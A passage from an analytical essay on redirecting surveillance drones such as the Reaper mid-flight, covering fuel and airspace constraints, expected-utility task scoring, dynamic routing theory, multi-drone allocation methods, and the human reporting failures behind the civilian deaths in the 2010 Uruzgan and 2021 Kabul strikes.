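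At 10:00 the division's staff divert the aircraft to the valley. The crew needs a new radio frequency and chat room, the convoy's route, and permission to enter the airspace. It also has to redraw the emergency mission, the stored route the Reaper follows if it loses its control link, because the old one was drawn for the road. Crews must check the emergency mission's status at least once an hour. If this crew checked only that often, it could fly in the valley for most of an hour before anyone noticed that the route was out of date.

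When a new crew takes over at noon, the outgoing crew has to brief them on the mission as it now stands, including the fuel, weapons and emergency route, because the new crew may have read only the original plan.

A mortar in a walled compound starts firing on the convoy at 15:00. The change of task adds more rules than the diversion did, even though the aircraft barely moves, because the crew has gone from watching to preparing an attack. The crew must now know exactly where the convoy's soldiers are, and the controller seeks approval, which arrives after 20 minutes. Just before release, the sensor operator sees two children walk into the compound, and the controller aborts. The mortar team later drives away while the crew is still waiting for a new clearance, so the crew has kept to the constraint but failed at the objective.

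At 19:00 a helicopter crashes in hills an hour's flight from the valley and six miles from the border. The rescue force wants the Reaper directly overhead, but may not know about the ten-mile limit, which came from the original plan. The crew has to tell the rescue force about the limit, then view the site from an angle. Nobody has studied the air defences in those hills for this flight either. The U.S. Air Force lists exposure to such threats as one of the two main limitations of dynamic targeting, along with staff having less time to work out whether the weapon suits the target.

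The crew has to recalculate the fuel limit. To get home from the hills, the aircraft needs 2.5 × 160 = 400 pounds, plus the unchanged 400-pound reserve, so bingo fuel is now 800 pounds. If the crew had kept the morning's figure of 560 pounds, the aircraft would have reached the airfield with 160 pounds, well below the 300 at which a pilot must declare an emergency.

The aircraft reaches the hills at 20:00 with 1,440 pounds of fuel, as another crew prepares to take over. It could search until midnight and land at 02:30 on that fuel, but to land at midnight as planned, it has to leave at 21:30, when a second Reaper arrives to continue the search. The first Reaper lands after 20 hours with 800 pounds of fuel and all its missiles, having spent only five hours over the road.

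### When central tasking is too slow

In *An Evolution in Intelligence Doctrine*, Haley (2012), an Air Force captain who had helped coordinate surveillance flights in Afghanistan, argued that real battalions there often did not get aircraft as promptly as the invented ones. More than 80 per cent of the surveillance requests the air commander received came from battalions and regiments, which had to submit them at least 72 hours ahead for review at four or more headquarters. Yet many ground operations were approved only hours before they began. Adding a single target to an aircraft's list during a flight very often took more than 30 minutes.

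Haley gives the example of a U-2, a crewed spy plane, looking for the place where an enemy commander sleeps. During the flight, an informant reports that the commander has moved. Changing the aircraft's list will take 30 minutes, and the aircraft has only 30 minutes left in the area, so nobody photographs the new location, even though everyone involved may have followed the procedure correctly.

Haley's remedy was the mission type order, which tells a unit what to achieve but not how. The headquarters would assign aircraft to a problem, such as finding roadside bombs, and the ground unit would then send changes straight to the people running the flight. American forces tried this during Operation Moshtarak in Helmand in February 2010. A Marine convoy hit several bombs and changed its route before the U-2 assigned to help it arrived. The people involved used radio and chat to replace all the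 aircraft's targets within minutes. In another case, intercepted conversations suggested that people were laying bombs in one area, and the mission's coordinators sent a Global Hawk to photograph it. The next day, Marines reported recovering a 40-pound bomb.

These cases show that direct tasking can work quickly, but not how often it beat the central system, because Haley helped run the missions and gives no count of failures. Central staff could also be fast when they treated a request as urgent. During the war in Iraq, a U-2 already in the air took its first pictures of possible landing zones 20 minutes after a call for help, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But an urgent call may get this treatment while dozens of battalions with ordinary requests wait.

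Haley wrote about the U-2 and Global Hawk, which worked through long lists of targets. The delay may have mattered less to a unit that already had a Reaper overhead and could talk to its crew, but it would still have affected a unit trying to get a Reaper.

The Air Force has since adopted much of the principle. Its *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) includes commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired result, among the principles of command, and recommends mission type orders "when appropriate". That qualifier still lets a headquarters approve individual targets, and adopting the principle does not show that a battalion now waits less.

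Redirecting a Reaper in seconds brings a different problem, because a ground unit could chase each new movement on the screen and lose sight of its objective. In its targeting doctrine, the U.S. Air Force warns that people caught up in the daily routine can concentrate on tactical details until their work becomes "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". Haley saw something similar in the slow system, where senior officers heard how many requests their aircraft had met but not whether the pictures had helped anyone.

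As a modest safeguard, the Air Force's guidance says that staff who divert an aircraft to an urgent target should identify the planned targets it may no longer reach and tell the people who schedule strikes and surveillance. On the invented flight, someone would have to report, before the first battalion sent a patrol down the road, that the Reaper had stopped watching it at ten in the morning.

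## How should a new task be weighed against work already under way?

A commander who sends a Reaper to a new task takes it away from its current one, so someone has to compare the two. The Air Force requires the new target to rank higher, but this test can mislead staff because the aircraft may arrive too late or find cloud over the target.

### From a rank to a value

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Air Force, studied this problem after the early years of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* (Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren, 2007) describes how a headquarters merged all surveillance requests into one prioritised list. The list ranked the tasks, but staff had no structured way to record how much more important one task was than the next. When a target appeared that might be visible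 for only a few minutes, they could not tell how much they would lose by dropping another task to observe it.

Suppose a new task worth 100 points goes to the top of the list, and an aircraft can do it only by abandoning the next two tasks. If those are worth 95 and 90 points, switching gains 100 points but loses 185. If they are worth 20 and 5, it loses only 25. The three tasks rank in the same order in both cases, so the ranking alone can't show whether the aircraft should switch.

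Under RAND's remedy, staff first link each task in writing to the objectives above it. In RAND's example, "protect U.S. forces" leads to monitoring chemical, biological and nuclear weapons activity, which leads to watching suspected storage sites. Staff then give each objective and task a utility, a number for its relative importance. Finally, they estimate the chance that the aircraft will get what it is sent for, given the weather and the enemy's efforts to hide. They multiply utility by this chance to get expected utility, and assign and reassign aircraft on that basis. The full report, *A Strategies-to-Tasks Framework for Planning and Executing Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2007), proposes adding this information to the planning tools staff already use, so that they can quickly compare a sudden request with the work it would displace.

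### A more important task that loses

Suppose a Reaper has four hours left to watch a suspected bomb workshop, where staff hope to see a delivery. They value that sighting at 60 points and put the chance of getting it in that time at 70 per cent. An informant then reports an enemy commander at a farm 90 minutes' flight away. Finding the commander is worth 100 points.

Staff think there is a 50 per cent chance that the commander will still be there when the aircraft arrives. Broken cloud over the farm leaves a 60 per cent chance of a usable picture. After half an hour over the farm, the aircraft could fly back and watch the workshop for its last half hour. If a delivery is equally likely at any time, that half hour gives a 14 per cent chance of seeing one.

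- Stay: 60 × 0.70 = 42 points
- Divert and return: (100 × 0.50 × 0.60) + (60 × 0.14) = 38.4 points

The aircraft should stay, although finding the commander is much more important than its current task. The margin is small, and diverting would be the better choice if an improved forecast raised the chance of a usable picture above 67 per cent. Staff should also look for a closer aircraft. One that could arrive in 20 minutes might have an 85 per cent chance of finding the commander at home, which would make the trip worth 51 points even with the same cloud cover.

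With these chances, diverting the drone makes sense only if the new task is worth at least 1.87 times as much as the old one. From a ranked list, staff can tell only that the ratio is above 1.

The hours the crew has already spent watching the workshop should affect the decision to stay or leave only if they change what the crew can expect from the next four hours, for example because a delivery has already come.

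### When requests keep arriving

Comparing only two tasks ignores requests that will arrive later. In *A Stochastic and Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem in the Euclidean Plane*, Bertsimas and van Ryzin (1990) studied what they called the dynamic travelling repairman problem, in which a vehicle serves requests that appear at random times and places. The vehicle's controllers learn of each request only when it arrives. They aimed to minimise the average time from a request's arrival to its completion, rather than the distance travelled.

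Five quantities describe the problem:

- λ, the average number of requests per hour
- A, the area in which they appear, taken here as a square with every point equally likely
- v, the vehicle's speed
- s, the average time it spends at each request
- ρ = λs, the share of its time that this on-site work takes up

Bertsimas and van Ryzin set the vehicle's speed to 1. *Distributed and Adaptive Algorithms for Vehicle Routing* (Pavone, Frazzoli and Bullo, 2009) gives the results for any speed and any number of vehicles, and uses a team of surveillance drones as its motivating example.

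When requests are rare (ρ close to 0), the best achievable average time is

T = 0.383 √A / v + s

The constant is the average distance from the centre of a unit square to a random point in it. The vehicle can achieve this time by waiting at the centre, serving requests in order of arrival, and returning to the centre after each one.

When the vehicle is almost fully occupied (ρ close to 1), the best time is approximately

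T = 0.253 λA / (v²(1 − ρ)²)

The constant in the heavy-load formula is β²/2, or about 0.253. The number β, about 0.7120, comes from the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of points. For a large number n of random points in a region of area A, that tour is about β√(nA) long. In 1990, Bertsimas and van Ryzin could prove only that the constant was at least 0.023, but they conjectured that it was at least 0.25.

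The squared term comes from the travel between requests. To keep up, the vehicle has to finish one request every 1/λ hours on average. Work on site takes s hours of that, which leaves (1 − ρ)/λ hours to reach the next request. If N requests are waiting, the nearest is typically about √(A/N) away, so the trips are short enough only when N is large. Halving the time left for travel halves the distance the vehicle can cover, so four times as many requests must be waiting.

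Suppose a drone flies at 200 miles per hour, covers a square with 100-mile sides, and spends exactly 30 minutes on each request.

| Share of time on site (ρ) | Requests per hour | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | 41 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | At least 1.1 hours |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | At least 2.5 hours |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | Roughly 11 hours |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | Roughly 48 hours |

The two middle figures are lower limits from a bound that Bertsimas and van Ryzin proved for any load, and the last two come from the heavy-load formula. Going from 1.8 to 1.9 requests an hour adds one request every ten hours but roughly quadruples the average time. At an ordinary service desk, where nobody has to travel, the same change would only about double the wait.

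The order of service also matters. If the drone in this example took requests in order of arrival, it would fly an average of 52 miles between them. Each request would take about 46 minutes, so the queue would grow without limit above 1.3 requests an hour. In Bertsimas and van Ryzin's example, where on-site work was short compared with travel, this policy failed once on-site work took up more than about a fifth of the vehicle's time. Always going to the nearest request did best in their simulations, with times about 20 per cent below those of a policy that collected requests into batches and flew the shortest tour through each. Judging by the constant from the simulations, nearest-first was still about 60 per cent above the best possible time under heavy load. It can also leave a remote request waiting while closer ones keep arriving.

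At 1.9 requests an hour, adding a second aircraft to share the work cuts the time each spends on site from 95 per cent to 47.5 per cent, well below the level at which delay rises steeply. Giving some requests priority shortens their wait, but delay still rises steeply as the aircraft near full use. *Dynamic Multi-Vehicle Routing with Multiple Classes of Demands* (2009) extends the model to several classes of request and derives a lower bound on delay with the same (1 − ρ)² in the denominator.

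Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for a real Reaper. Its fuel is limited, its requests cluster in time and place, and many are worthless after an hour, let alone 48 hours. The model's exact waiting times therefore don't apply, but waits probably still grow as the aircraft nears full use, because that growth comes from the travel between requests. A headquarters that wants a quick response has to leave its aircraft some spare time, even though that time will look wasted on most days.

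### Fitting a task into a schedule

An aircraft can often do the new task without dropping an old one. The simplest way to fit it in is to keep the existing order of stops and try the new task at every position. Suppose a drone is about to fly 30 miles east to stop A, 40 miles north to B, and 30 miles west to C. A new stop, X, lies 20 miles east of the midpoint between A and B. Visiting X between A and B adds 17 miles. Visiting it before A, or between B and C, adds 52, and leaving it until the end adds 54.

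A longer detour is sometimes the better choice because it gets the drone to X sooner. If the drone spends 30 minutes at each stop, it reaches X in 16 minutes by going there first, but in 47 minutes by going to A first. An algorithm can account for this by scoring each possible position for X in the route. In RAND's terms, the score is the expected value of reaching X at that time, minus the value the later stops lose because of the delay.

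With several aircraft, the planner also has to choose which one to send. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) notes that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best answer quickly as the number of tasks grows. Many researchers therefore use auctions. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes one version, in which each robot tries every candidate task in every position in its route and bids according to how much the best position would add. The robots exchange bids, and the highest bidder for each task keeps it. Each robot then heads for the first task on its route and keeps the rest planned for later.

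A new task can reopen all of these assignments or only some. Under full replanning, the vehicles give up their unfinished tasks and divide up all the tasks again, which can produce a better schedule but takes longer and may change where every vehicle goes next. *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on drone swarms, describes a common form in which the whole swarm stops moving until its members agree. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so it would have to circle and burn fuel. Any part of the swarm that is out of radio contact won't get the instruction to replan. *CC-OPI* instead has drones handle a new task locally, the same way they handle the completion of an old one.

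Partial replanning leaves most assignments unchanged. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024), a survey, describes a version of the auction that assigns new tasks quickly without reassigning all the old ones, and suggests involving fewer vehicles to speed it up. According to *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), the performance of such methods depends critically on how long the vehicles take to agree again. The drawback of partial replanning is that old decisions stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. After five insertions, a route may zigzag in a way no planner would have chosen from the start. A headquarters could insert an urgent task at once and replan the rest while the aircraft is on its way.

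### Speed against distance in a multi-drone study

*Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a very fast planning method, tested in simulation, for fixed-wing drones that leave one base, visit scattered targets and return. Fixed-wing aircraft can't turn on the spot, so the planner measures distance along Dubins paths, which join circular turns with straight lines, and uses the same paths for choosing tasks and for flying. Once an aircraft has passed a target, the flying distance back to it may be much longer than the straight-line distance on a map.

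Before the flight, the planner groups the targets into clusters, one for each drone. It doesn't fix the order of tasks in advance, but picks a drone's next task whenever the drone finishes one. A new task joins the cluster with the nearest centre and is assigned to that cluster's drone. If a drone fails, the planner reassigns its unfinished tasks to the remaining drones by the same rule.

Liu and colleagues' method produced each plan in about 0.0003 seconds. They compared it with simulated annealing, which makes many random changes to a schedule and gradually tightens the rule for keeping them. Their method was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, but its paths were 9.57 per cent longer.

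That is a poor trade-off for a Reaper. The slower method would take roughly 3 to 30 seconds, which hardly matters when a transit lasts half an hour. On a 1,000-mile route, 9.57 per cent is about 96 miles, or 25 minutes at the Reaper's listed cruise speed. The fast method makes more sense for a large swarm of small drones that has to replan constantly on limited computers.

The study also leaves out most of what makes it hard to divert a drone. The simulated drones have enough fuel, there are no obstacles or dangerous areas, and new tasks have no deadlines. A drone already flying to a target takes no new assignment until it has finished there. The results therefore show how quickly a planner can add a task to a list, but not when a new task should interrupt the current one.

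### Guessed values

All of these methods need a value for each task, and the people who supply it may be guessing. Later RAND work supports this objection. The Air Force asked Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues to work out what Predators and Reapers had contributed to operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force* (2021) reports that the service had no consistent, data-based way to value any of its airborne surveillance, so the team designed one instead. Many units could not assess their surveillance regularly, and those that did tended to count things like hours of coverage, without asking whether the information had helped anyone. The team shared these findings with the Air Force in 2017, ten years after RAND had proposed putting numbers on the tasks.

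Staff who rank tasks are guessing too, and a number at least exposes the guess to criticism, but it can also look more certain than it is. The numbers are better used to find the point at which the decision changes. In the workshop example, staff need to know whether finding the commander is worth more than 1.87 times as much as seeing the delivery, not whether it is worth exactly 100 points. If everyone thinks the ratio is at least three, the aircraft should go. If estimates run from 1.5 to 2.5, the calculation doesn't settle the decision and someone has to use judgement.

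Staff could improve their guesses by recording the chance of success they gave each task and later comparing it with how often such tasks succeeded. This works better for chances than for utilities, since nobody can observe what a sighting was worth.

### Inflated requests

Units that want an aircraft also have a reason to exaggerate the priority of their requests. Lamb, who spent a year as director of surveillance for the coalition's southern command in Afghanistan, reports in *Gaming the System* (2014) that regional commands there nearly always filed requests under the highest priority they could, sometimes with only a tenuous link to it. The coalition headquarters then entered the requests into a spreadsheet that weighted them by priority and time, with little regard for the value of the intelligence. At least one command spent hundreds of staff hours working out the spreadsheet's formulas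 to win more flights.

The headquarters knew that some commands were overbidding but had no way to penalize them. When one of its managers failed to stop a command from overbidding, he advised another command to "game the system within reason". Some commands judged their success by how many flights they got, and one resented any attempt to find out whether a unit could use them.

Lamb relied heavily on personal experience and anonymous colleagues, and wrote about how flights were shared out each day rather than changes made during a flight. The temptation is probably at least as strong in flight, when staff have only minutes to question a claim. RAND's links between tasks and objectives would not remove it, because the Afghan commands already linked their requests to official priorities.

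Lamb proposes changing the incentives so that honest requests become a unit's best strategy. He cites a Marine intelligence officer who took surveillance time away from battalions that made careless requests. The battalions then sent in more focused ones, but went back to their old habits when the officer left. A headquarters could also give each unit a fixed number of priority points, so that every exaggerated request would use up points the unit might need later. Either measure could discourage a unit from calling for help when it really is in trouble, so troops under attack would need an exception, and staff would have to check afterwards how units had used it.

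### The cost of switching

Scores change as reports come in, and an aircraft that reroutes after every change can waste much of its flight. Suppose two sites are an hour apart and the higher score switches from one to the other every two hours. An aircraft that always goes to the higher-scoring site spends half its time flying between them, even if the difference is only a point or two.

Staff can prevent this by setting a penalty for each switch and diverting the aircraft only when the expected gain is larger than the penalty. The penalty should cover the time in transit, the work of briefing the crew and clearing new airspace, and the harm done by interrupting a continuous watch. The scores in the workshop example already include transit, so the penalty there should cover only the other items. If the chance of a usable picture rose to 70 per cent, diverting would score 1.4 points more than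 staying, so a penalty of two points would keep the aircraft where it was. Too high a penalty would keep the aircraft on its current task even when switching would be a real improvement.

*Adaptive Task Reallocation for Airborne Sensor Sharing*, by Beal, Usbeck and colleagues, describes MTIP, a system that shares cameras between organisations. Each time something changes, MTIP adjusts the current assignments instead of starting again. The designers wanted to avoid "thrashing" between plans that are almost equally good, because each reassignment adds radio traffic, gives the pilot more to think about, and may fail.

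MTIP was tested in a simulated earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area, where 14 drones from eight organisations had to photograph 666 sites such as dams, hospitals and phone masts. To imitate emergency calls, the simulation deleted waypoints at random from the planned routes. Coverage showed no significant drop until more than 30 per cent of the waypoints were gone, and at 70 per cent the drones still photographed about nine-tenths of the sites. Coverage fell much faster without sharing.

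The experiment compared sharing with no sharing, so it doesn't show how much the protection against thrashing contributed. It does suggest a less disruptive option than diverting an aircraft. The drones photographed other organisations' sites as they passed, from up to 20 kilometres away, when their cameras would otherwise have been idle, and they never changed course to do so. Staff should therefore check whether an aircraft can do the new task from its present route before deciding which task to give up.

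### What a score cannot express

Suppose an aircraft must not cross a border, and staff try to enforce this by deducting 1,000 points from a task's score for a crossing. A diversion with a 2 per cent chance of crossing then loses 20 points, so a task with an expected value of 44 points would still justify the diversion. Staff could raise the deduction to a million points, but then a one-in-10,000 chance of crossing would deduct 100 points, as much as finding the enemy commander is worth. The aircraft could then hardly fly near the border, even on a route that did not cross it.

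A score allows any factor to be traded against the others, even a constraint. Staff can prevent this by applying the constraints first, as hard limits, and scoring only the options that pass. They can then reject a route across the border, or one that brings the aircraft home below its fuel reserve, before anyone works out what the task is worth.

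## How reliable is live human direction?

A person directing a drone in real time can notice things that no planner foresaw, such as a child walking into a compound, and call off an attack. This protects people only if someone notices what matters and that information reaches whoever decides whether to strike. Two American strikes in Afghanistan, in Uruzgan province in February 2010 and in Kabul in August 2021, show how both conditions can fail. In each case, drones followed vehicles for hours while crews, analysts and commanders watched the video, but the strikes killed civilians whom the people in charge had mistaken for attackers.

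### Uruzgan, February 2010

At 3 a.m. on 21 February, an American special forces team landed near the village of Khod with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban bomb factory. The village was deserted, and the team intercepted radio calls telling fighters to prepare an attack. A few miles to the north, a gunship crew saw vehicles driving towards the village but couldn't tell whether the people in them were hostile, so the crew asked for a nearby Predator to take a closer look. Within minutes its crew, at Creech in Nevada, had the vehicles on camera. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reconstructs these events from the military's own transcripts and interviews.

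The ground force commander, who was with the team in Khod, would decide whether to attack. The Predator crew reported by radio to his joint terminal attack controller. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video but could not speak to the controller. They typed what they saw into a chat room, the mission intelligence coordinator read it aloud to the crew, and the pilot chose what to pass on. The screeners could not hear what the pilot told the controller.

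The gunship left at 05:34, short of fuel, and the Predator crew became the ground commander's main source of information about the vehicles. The fullest reconstruction of the next three hours is Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay drawn from the Army's investigation file. These are some of the main exchanges:

| Time | What people away from Khod saw or concluded | What the controller in Khod heard |
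|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | Screeners report one child, then two | "Two possible children" |
| 05:41 | The Predator crew sees what looks like a scuffle | Possible use of human shields |
| 07:10 | Screeners say the vehicles are leaving the area | Nothing of the screeners' view |
| After 07:30 | Screeners count 21 men, no women and two possible children, then revise the children to one adolescent | The same count, with the children described as early teens, then one adolescent |
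| After 08:20 | A military lawyer at Kandahar sees no grounds for an airstrike | Nothing |

The crew tended to interpret the video as evidence that the travellers were hostile. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the travellers stopped for dawn prayers, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. When the men got out without rifles, the crew supposed that the rifles were still in the vehicles. Nobody could see a mortar either, so the crew discussed whether the passengers might be sitting on one.

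The screeners made mistakes too. They agreed with the crew that some passengers had rifles, but Holder writes that none were armed. The screeners also counted no women, although there were women in the vehicles.

Just before seven, two fast jets flew over, although the ground commander had wanted helicopters waiting out of earshot. The vehicles had been heading south towards Khod, but now turned west. The pilot told the controller that he couldn't yet tell whether they were circling round to attack from the side or trying to leave. The screeners thought they were leaving, and wrote that they were too far from the troops to be attacking from the side. The coordinator answered that the jets had spooked them, but nobody passed the screeners' opinion to the controller.

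The pilot later told investigators that treating the vehicles as a possible flanking force was "the most conservative call". By "conservative" he meant guarding against an attack on the troops. One investigator, a former brigade commander, took the word to mean holding fire to avoid killing the wrong people.

The special forces headquarters at Kandahar could have corrected the error. A captain with three weeks in the job and little training ran its operations room overnight. He watched the video from time to time, wrote nothing in the log for two hours and woke none of his superiors. His replacement arrived at 07:35, took 15 to 20 minutes to catch up, saw that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and fetched the lawyer. A colleague measured the distance as 12.8 kilometres. The lawyer advised the headquarters' commander that he saw neither a hostile act nor hostile intent, and the staff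 agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

Nobody told the ground commander about this plan. He had probably switched off his satellite equipment to save its batteries, so the staff would have had to send a chat message to Nevada for the pilot to relay by radio. He was hearing intercepted calls for fighters to gather, and reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages. He concluded that the enemy was surrounding him and that the vehicles could arrive in 15 to 20 minutes, but one of the helicopter pilots thought the drive would take about three hours. The ground commander says he told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to attack. Investigators couldn't confirm this because the transcripts of his reports stopped at 06:50.

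At 08:46, two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. Someone watching reported women in the wreckage within six minutes, and someone reported children within 25. The travellers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they had driven together at night for safety. Village elders named 23 dead, while the military's investigators counted 15 or 16. One investigator said the vehicles were 15 kilometres from Khod when the helicopters hit them, and Holder says 21, but the same investigator put them only about 5.5 kilometres away at the start.

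### What the Uruzgan inquiry found

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, found fault at several levels. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the drone crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The command posts failed to analyse the situation or give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles posed no threat, and he did not clearly understand who was in them or where they were going. The inquiry called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition, reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior ones and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew.

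McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement. Holder builds on this finding. To justify a strike, the people involved needed to identify weapons, men of fighting age and threatening movement. Holder argues that they spent the morning looking for evidence of each and never seriously asked whether the travellers might not be insurgents. The transcripts support this account of the crew. But the lawyer at Kandahar applied the same rules to the same video and advised against a strike, so the rules did provide a reason to stop. His advice never reached Khod. Holder acknowledges that one case can't show how common the problem is.

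From about 14,000 feet, and at first with only an infrared picture, the crew could not have known who the passengers were or why they were travelling. It could not reliably judge a child's age or see inside a bundle. But it could have known the vehicles' direction and their distance from Khod, and it did know that the screeners disagreed with it. A more senior officer at Bagram also missed the vehicles' direction, although an icon in the corner of the video showed it. He pressed Kandahar for a strike, believing the vehicles were still approaching the troops.

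### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a bomber from the Islamic State's Afghan branch killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport during the U.S. evacuation. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, described the strike that followed three days later. In the 36 hours before the strike, American commanders received more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats. According to several, the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six Reapers were watching a compound that analysts had linked to the group.

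A white Corolla arrived there at 08:52 on 29 August. Two men got out, took a bag from a third man and drove off, and the drones followed. Over the next eight hours the car picked up and dropped off passengers and stopped twice at a building that housed an aid organisation. Men loaded its boot with items the watchers took for explosives before it left that building for the last time at 15:47. At 16:51 it backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day, and a single Hellfire missile hit it two minutes later.

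The missile killed three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and the compound was his family's home. The strike cell, the team in Qatar that directed the attack, had reported only two adult men there. To reduce the risk to civilians, it had chosen a parked target and a missile that would explode inside the car. Striking a parked car can reduce that risk when the ground around it is empty, but this car was parked where children lived.

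Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, spent 45 days on the case and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he found the initial interest in the car reasonable, but confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, shaped the rest of the day. For example, the Islamic State had used a computer bag in the airport bombing, so the bag that the men collected looked sinister. Said told Stars and Stripes (2021) and other news organisations that he considered the strike "an honest mistake" and not criminal negligence.

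Central Command's investigators recorded similar misreadings. The New York Times went to court for their report and received 66 partly redacted pages, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023). NationofChange's *Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed in 2021 drone* (2023), which draws on the newspaper's reporting, says analysts took a package for explosives because of its size and how carefully people handled it. They also took the driver's "erratic route" as an attempt to avoid surveillance.

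The watchers could not have learned from the video alone what was in the packages, and McKenzie's account implies that they did not know about the aid office. But one child was visible on the recording two minutes before the launch. The people watching live "100% did not pick up on the child", Said told reporters, according to CBS News. Investigators found the child when they studied the video carefully and without pressure. CIA operators were also watching through a drone and saw children moments before impact. By then, a warning would have had to pass from the CIA to another organisation and on to the crew within seconds.

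Said also found that the teams operating the drones could give the strike cell context only through a secure chat room. He recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing with the strike cell and its supporting teams, and better assessment of whether civilians are present.

### Why eight hours of watching did not help

McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", because the cell had followed the car for eight hours. Later in the same briefing he said his forces had lacked time to establish the target's "pattern of life", or what the people there normally do. The two statements are compatible, because a crew can follow a car for a day and see where it goes without learning whether the driver carries jugs and bags every Sunday.

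Long observation can make a mistake worse, because each ambiguous event seems to support it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds that a suspicion is true by the ratio of the new observation's probability if the suspicion is true to its probability if the suspicion is false. If analysts start with a 5 per cent chance that a particular car carries a bomb, the odds are 1 to 19. They then see four things, each of which they consider three times as likely with a bomber as with anyone else. If the four are independent, the odds become 81 to 19, a probability of 81 per cent.

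Now suppose that ordinary drivers do these things nearly as often, so that the true multiplier is only 1.2. The same four observations should then raise the probability from 5 per cent to just under 10. The analysts overestimated how unusual the events were. Watching for another four hours would not correct that error, but someone who knew how aid workers in Kabul spend their days might.

A vehicle's movement is very little evidence of hostility if the people watching would read almost any movement as hostile. In Uruzgan, the team treated driving south as an approach and driving west as flanking. When investigators asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, he answered that it could have "travelled north".

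### Would planning have been safer?

Strikes ordered in flight are plausibly more dangerous to civilians than planned ones, because planners have longer to study a place and more people to check their conclusions. The two inquiries can't establish this. Investigators looked at these strikes because they had gone badly, so their findings can show how errors happened but not how often. The findings also leave out attacks that a crew called off in time.

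Comparing the rate of civilian deaths in planned and dynamic strikes would be better, but the result could still mislead. Suppose civilians die in 1 per cent of strikes in open country and 10 per cent of strikes in towns, whether planned or dynamic. If nine-tenths of planned strikes and three-tenths of dynamic ones are in open country, civilians will die in 1.9 per cent of planned strikes and 7.3 per cent of dynamic ones. The dynamic strikes look almost four times as dangerous, although live direction adds no risk in this example. A fair comparison would have to match strikes by setting, urgency and distance from friendly troops.

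The death counts are another difficulty, since the military's figure for Uruzgan was about a third lower than the elders'. In Kabul, Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike, but senior officers kept defending the strike for days, citing a second explosion as evidence of a bomb. McKenzie's investigators later concluded that a propane tank was the most likely cause. If the people who misread the video before a strike also assess the results, their errors may never appear in the data.

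Said limited his recommendations to urgent, defensive strikes in cities, because counterterrorism strikes normally follow days of surveillance. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that the case raises questions about how the whole drone programme identifies targets. The objection has some merit, because longer surveillance can also start from a wrong identification, and the extra days help most when someone uses them to look for evidence against that identification.

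### When the instruction is wrong

A crew can understand an order correctly, carry it out exactly and still kill the wrong people. In Kabul the missile hit the car that the strike cell had chosen, but the strike cell had chosen the wrong car. A faster link or a more accurate weapon would have made no difference, and repeating the order back would only have confirmed that everyone had the same target.

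The safeguard against this is to have someone independent challenge the belief behind the order. A commander could assign one person to argue for the innocent explanation directly to the decision-maker. Staff could write down early what they would expect to see if they were wrong. For the Corolla, they might have listed a day of ordinary deliveries, or a return to a family home. Another analyst could look only for civilians, since people concentrating on a suspect may miss a child at the edge of the picture.

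A challenge takes time, which troops under fire may not have. In Uruzgan there was probably enough. The officer arranging air support at Kandahar thought the vehicles would need 35 to 45 minutes to reach Khod, even if they turned round at once, and the Predator crew could have warned the troops if the vehicles turned. The ground commander estimated 15 to 20 minutes, which would still have left time for a short call to the lawyer, if he had known that the lawyer was looking at the case.

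### When a sound instruction changes on the way

At about 05:40 in Uruzgan, the ground commander asked for aircraft to come closer in case he needed them. He called the request an "AirTIC", an informal special forces term based on "troops in contact", meaning soldiers are exchanging fire with the enemy. By 06:01, the request had reached the helicopter base as simply "troops in contact". The helicopter crews rushed to take off, believing that dozens of Taliban were closing in on the team, and one pilot thought the soldiers were "about to get rolled".

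The misunderstanding was only part of the cause of the strike, since the ground commander later decided to attack and cleared the helicopters to do so. But because of it, two crews who might have assessed the vehicles without preconceptions arrived expecting to rescue someone. McHale called the AirTIC an improper declaration, because it could draw aircraft away from troops who really were under fire. An officer at Bagram said the correct term was "priority immediate".

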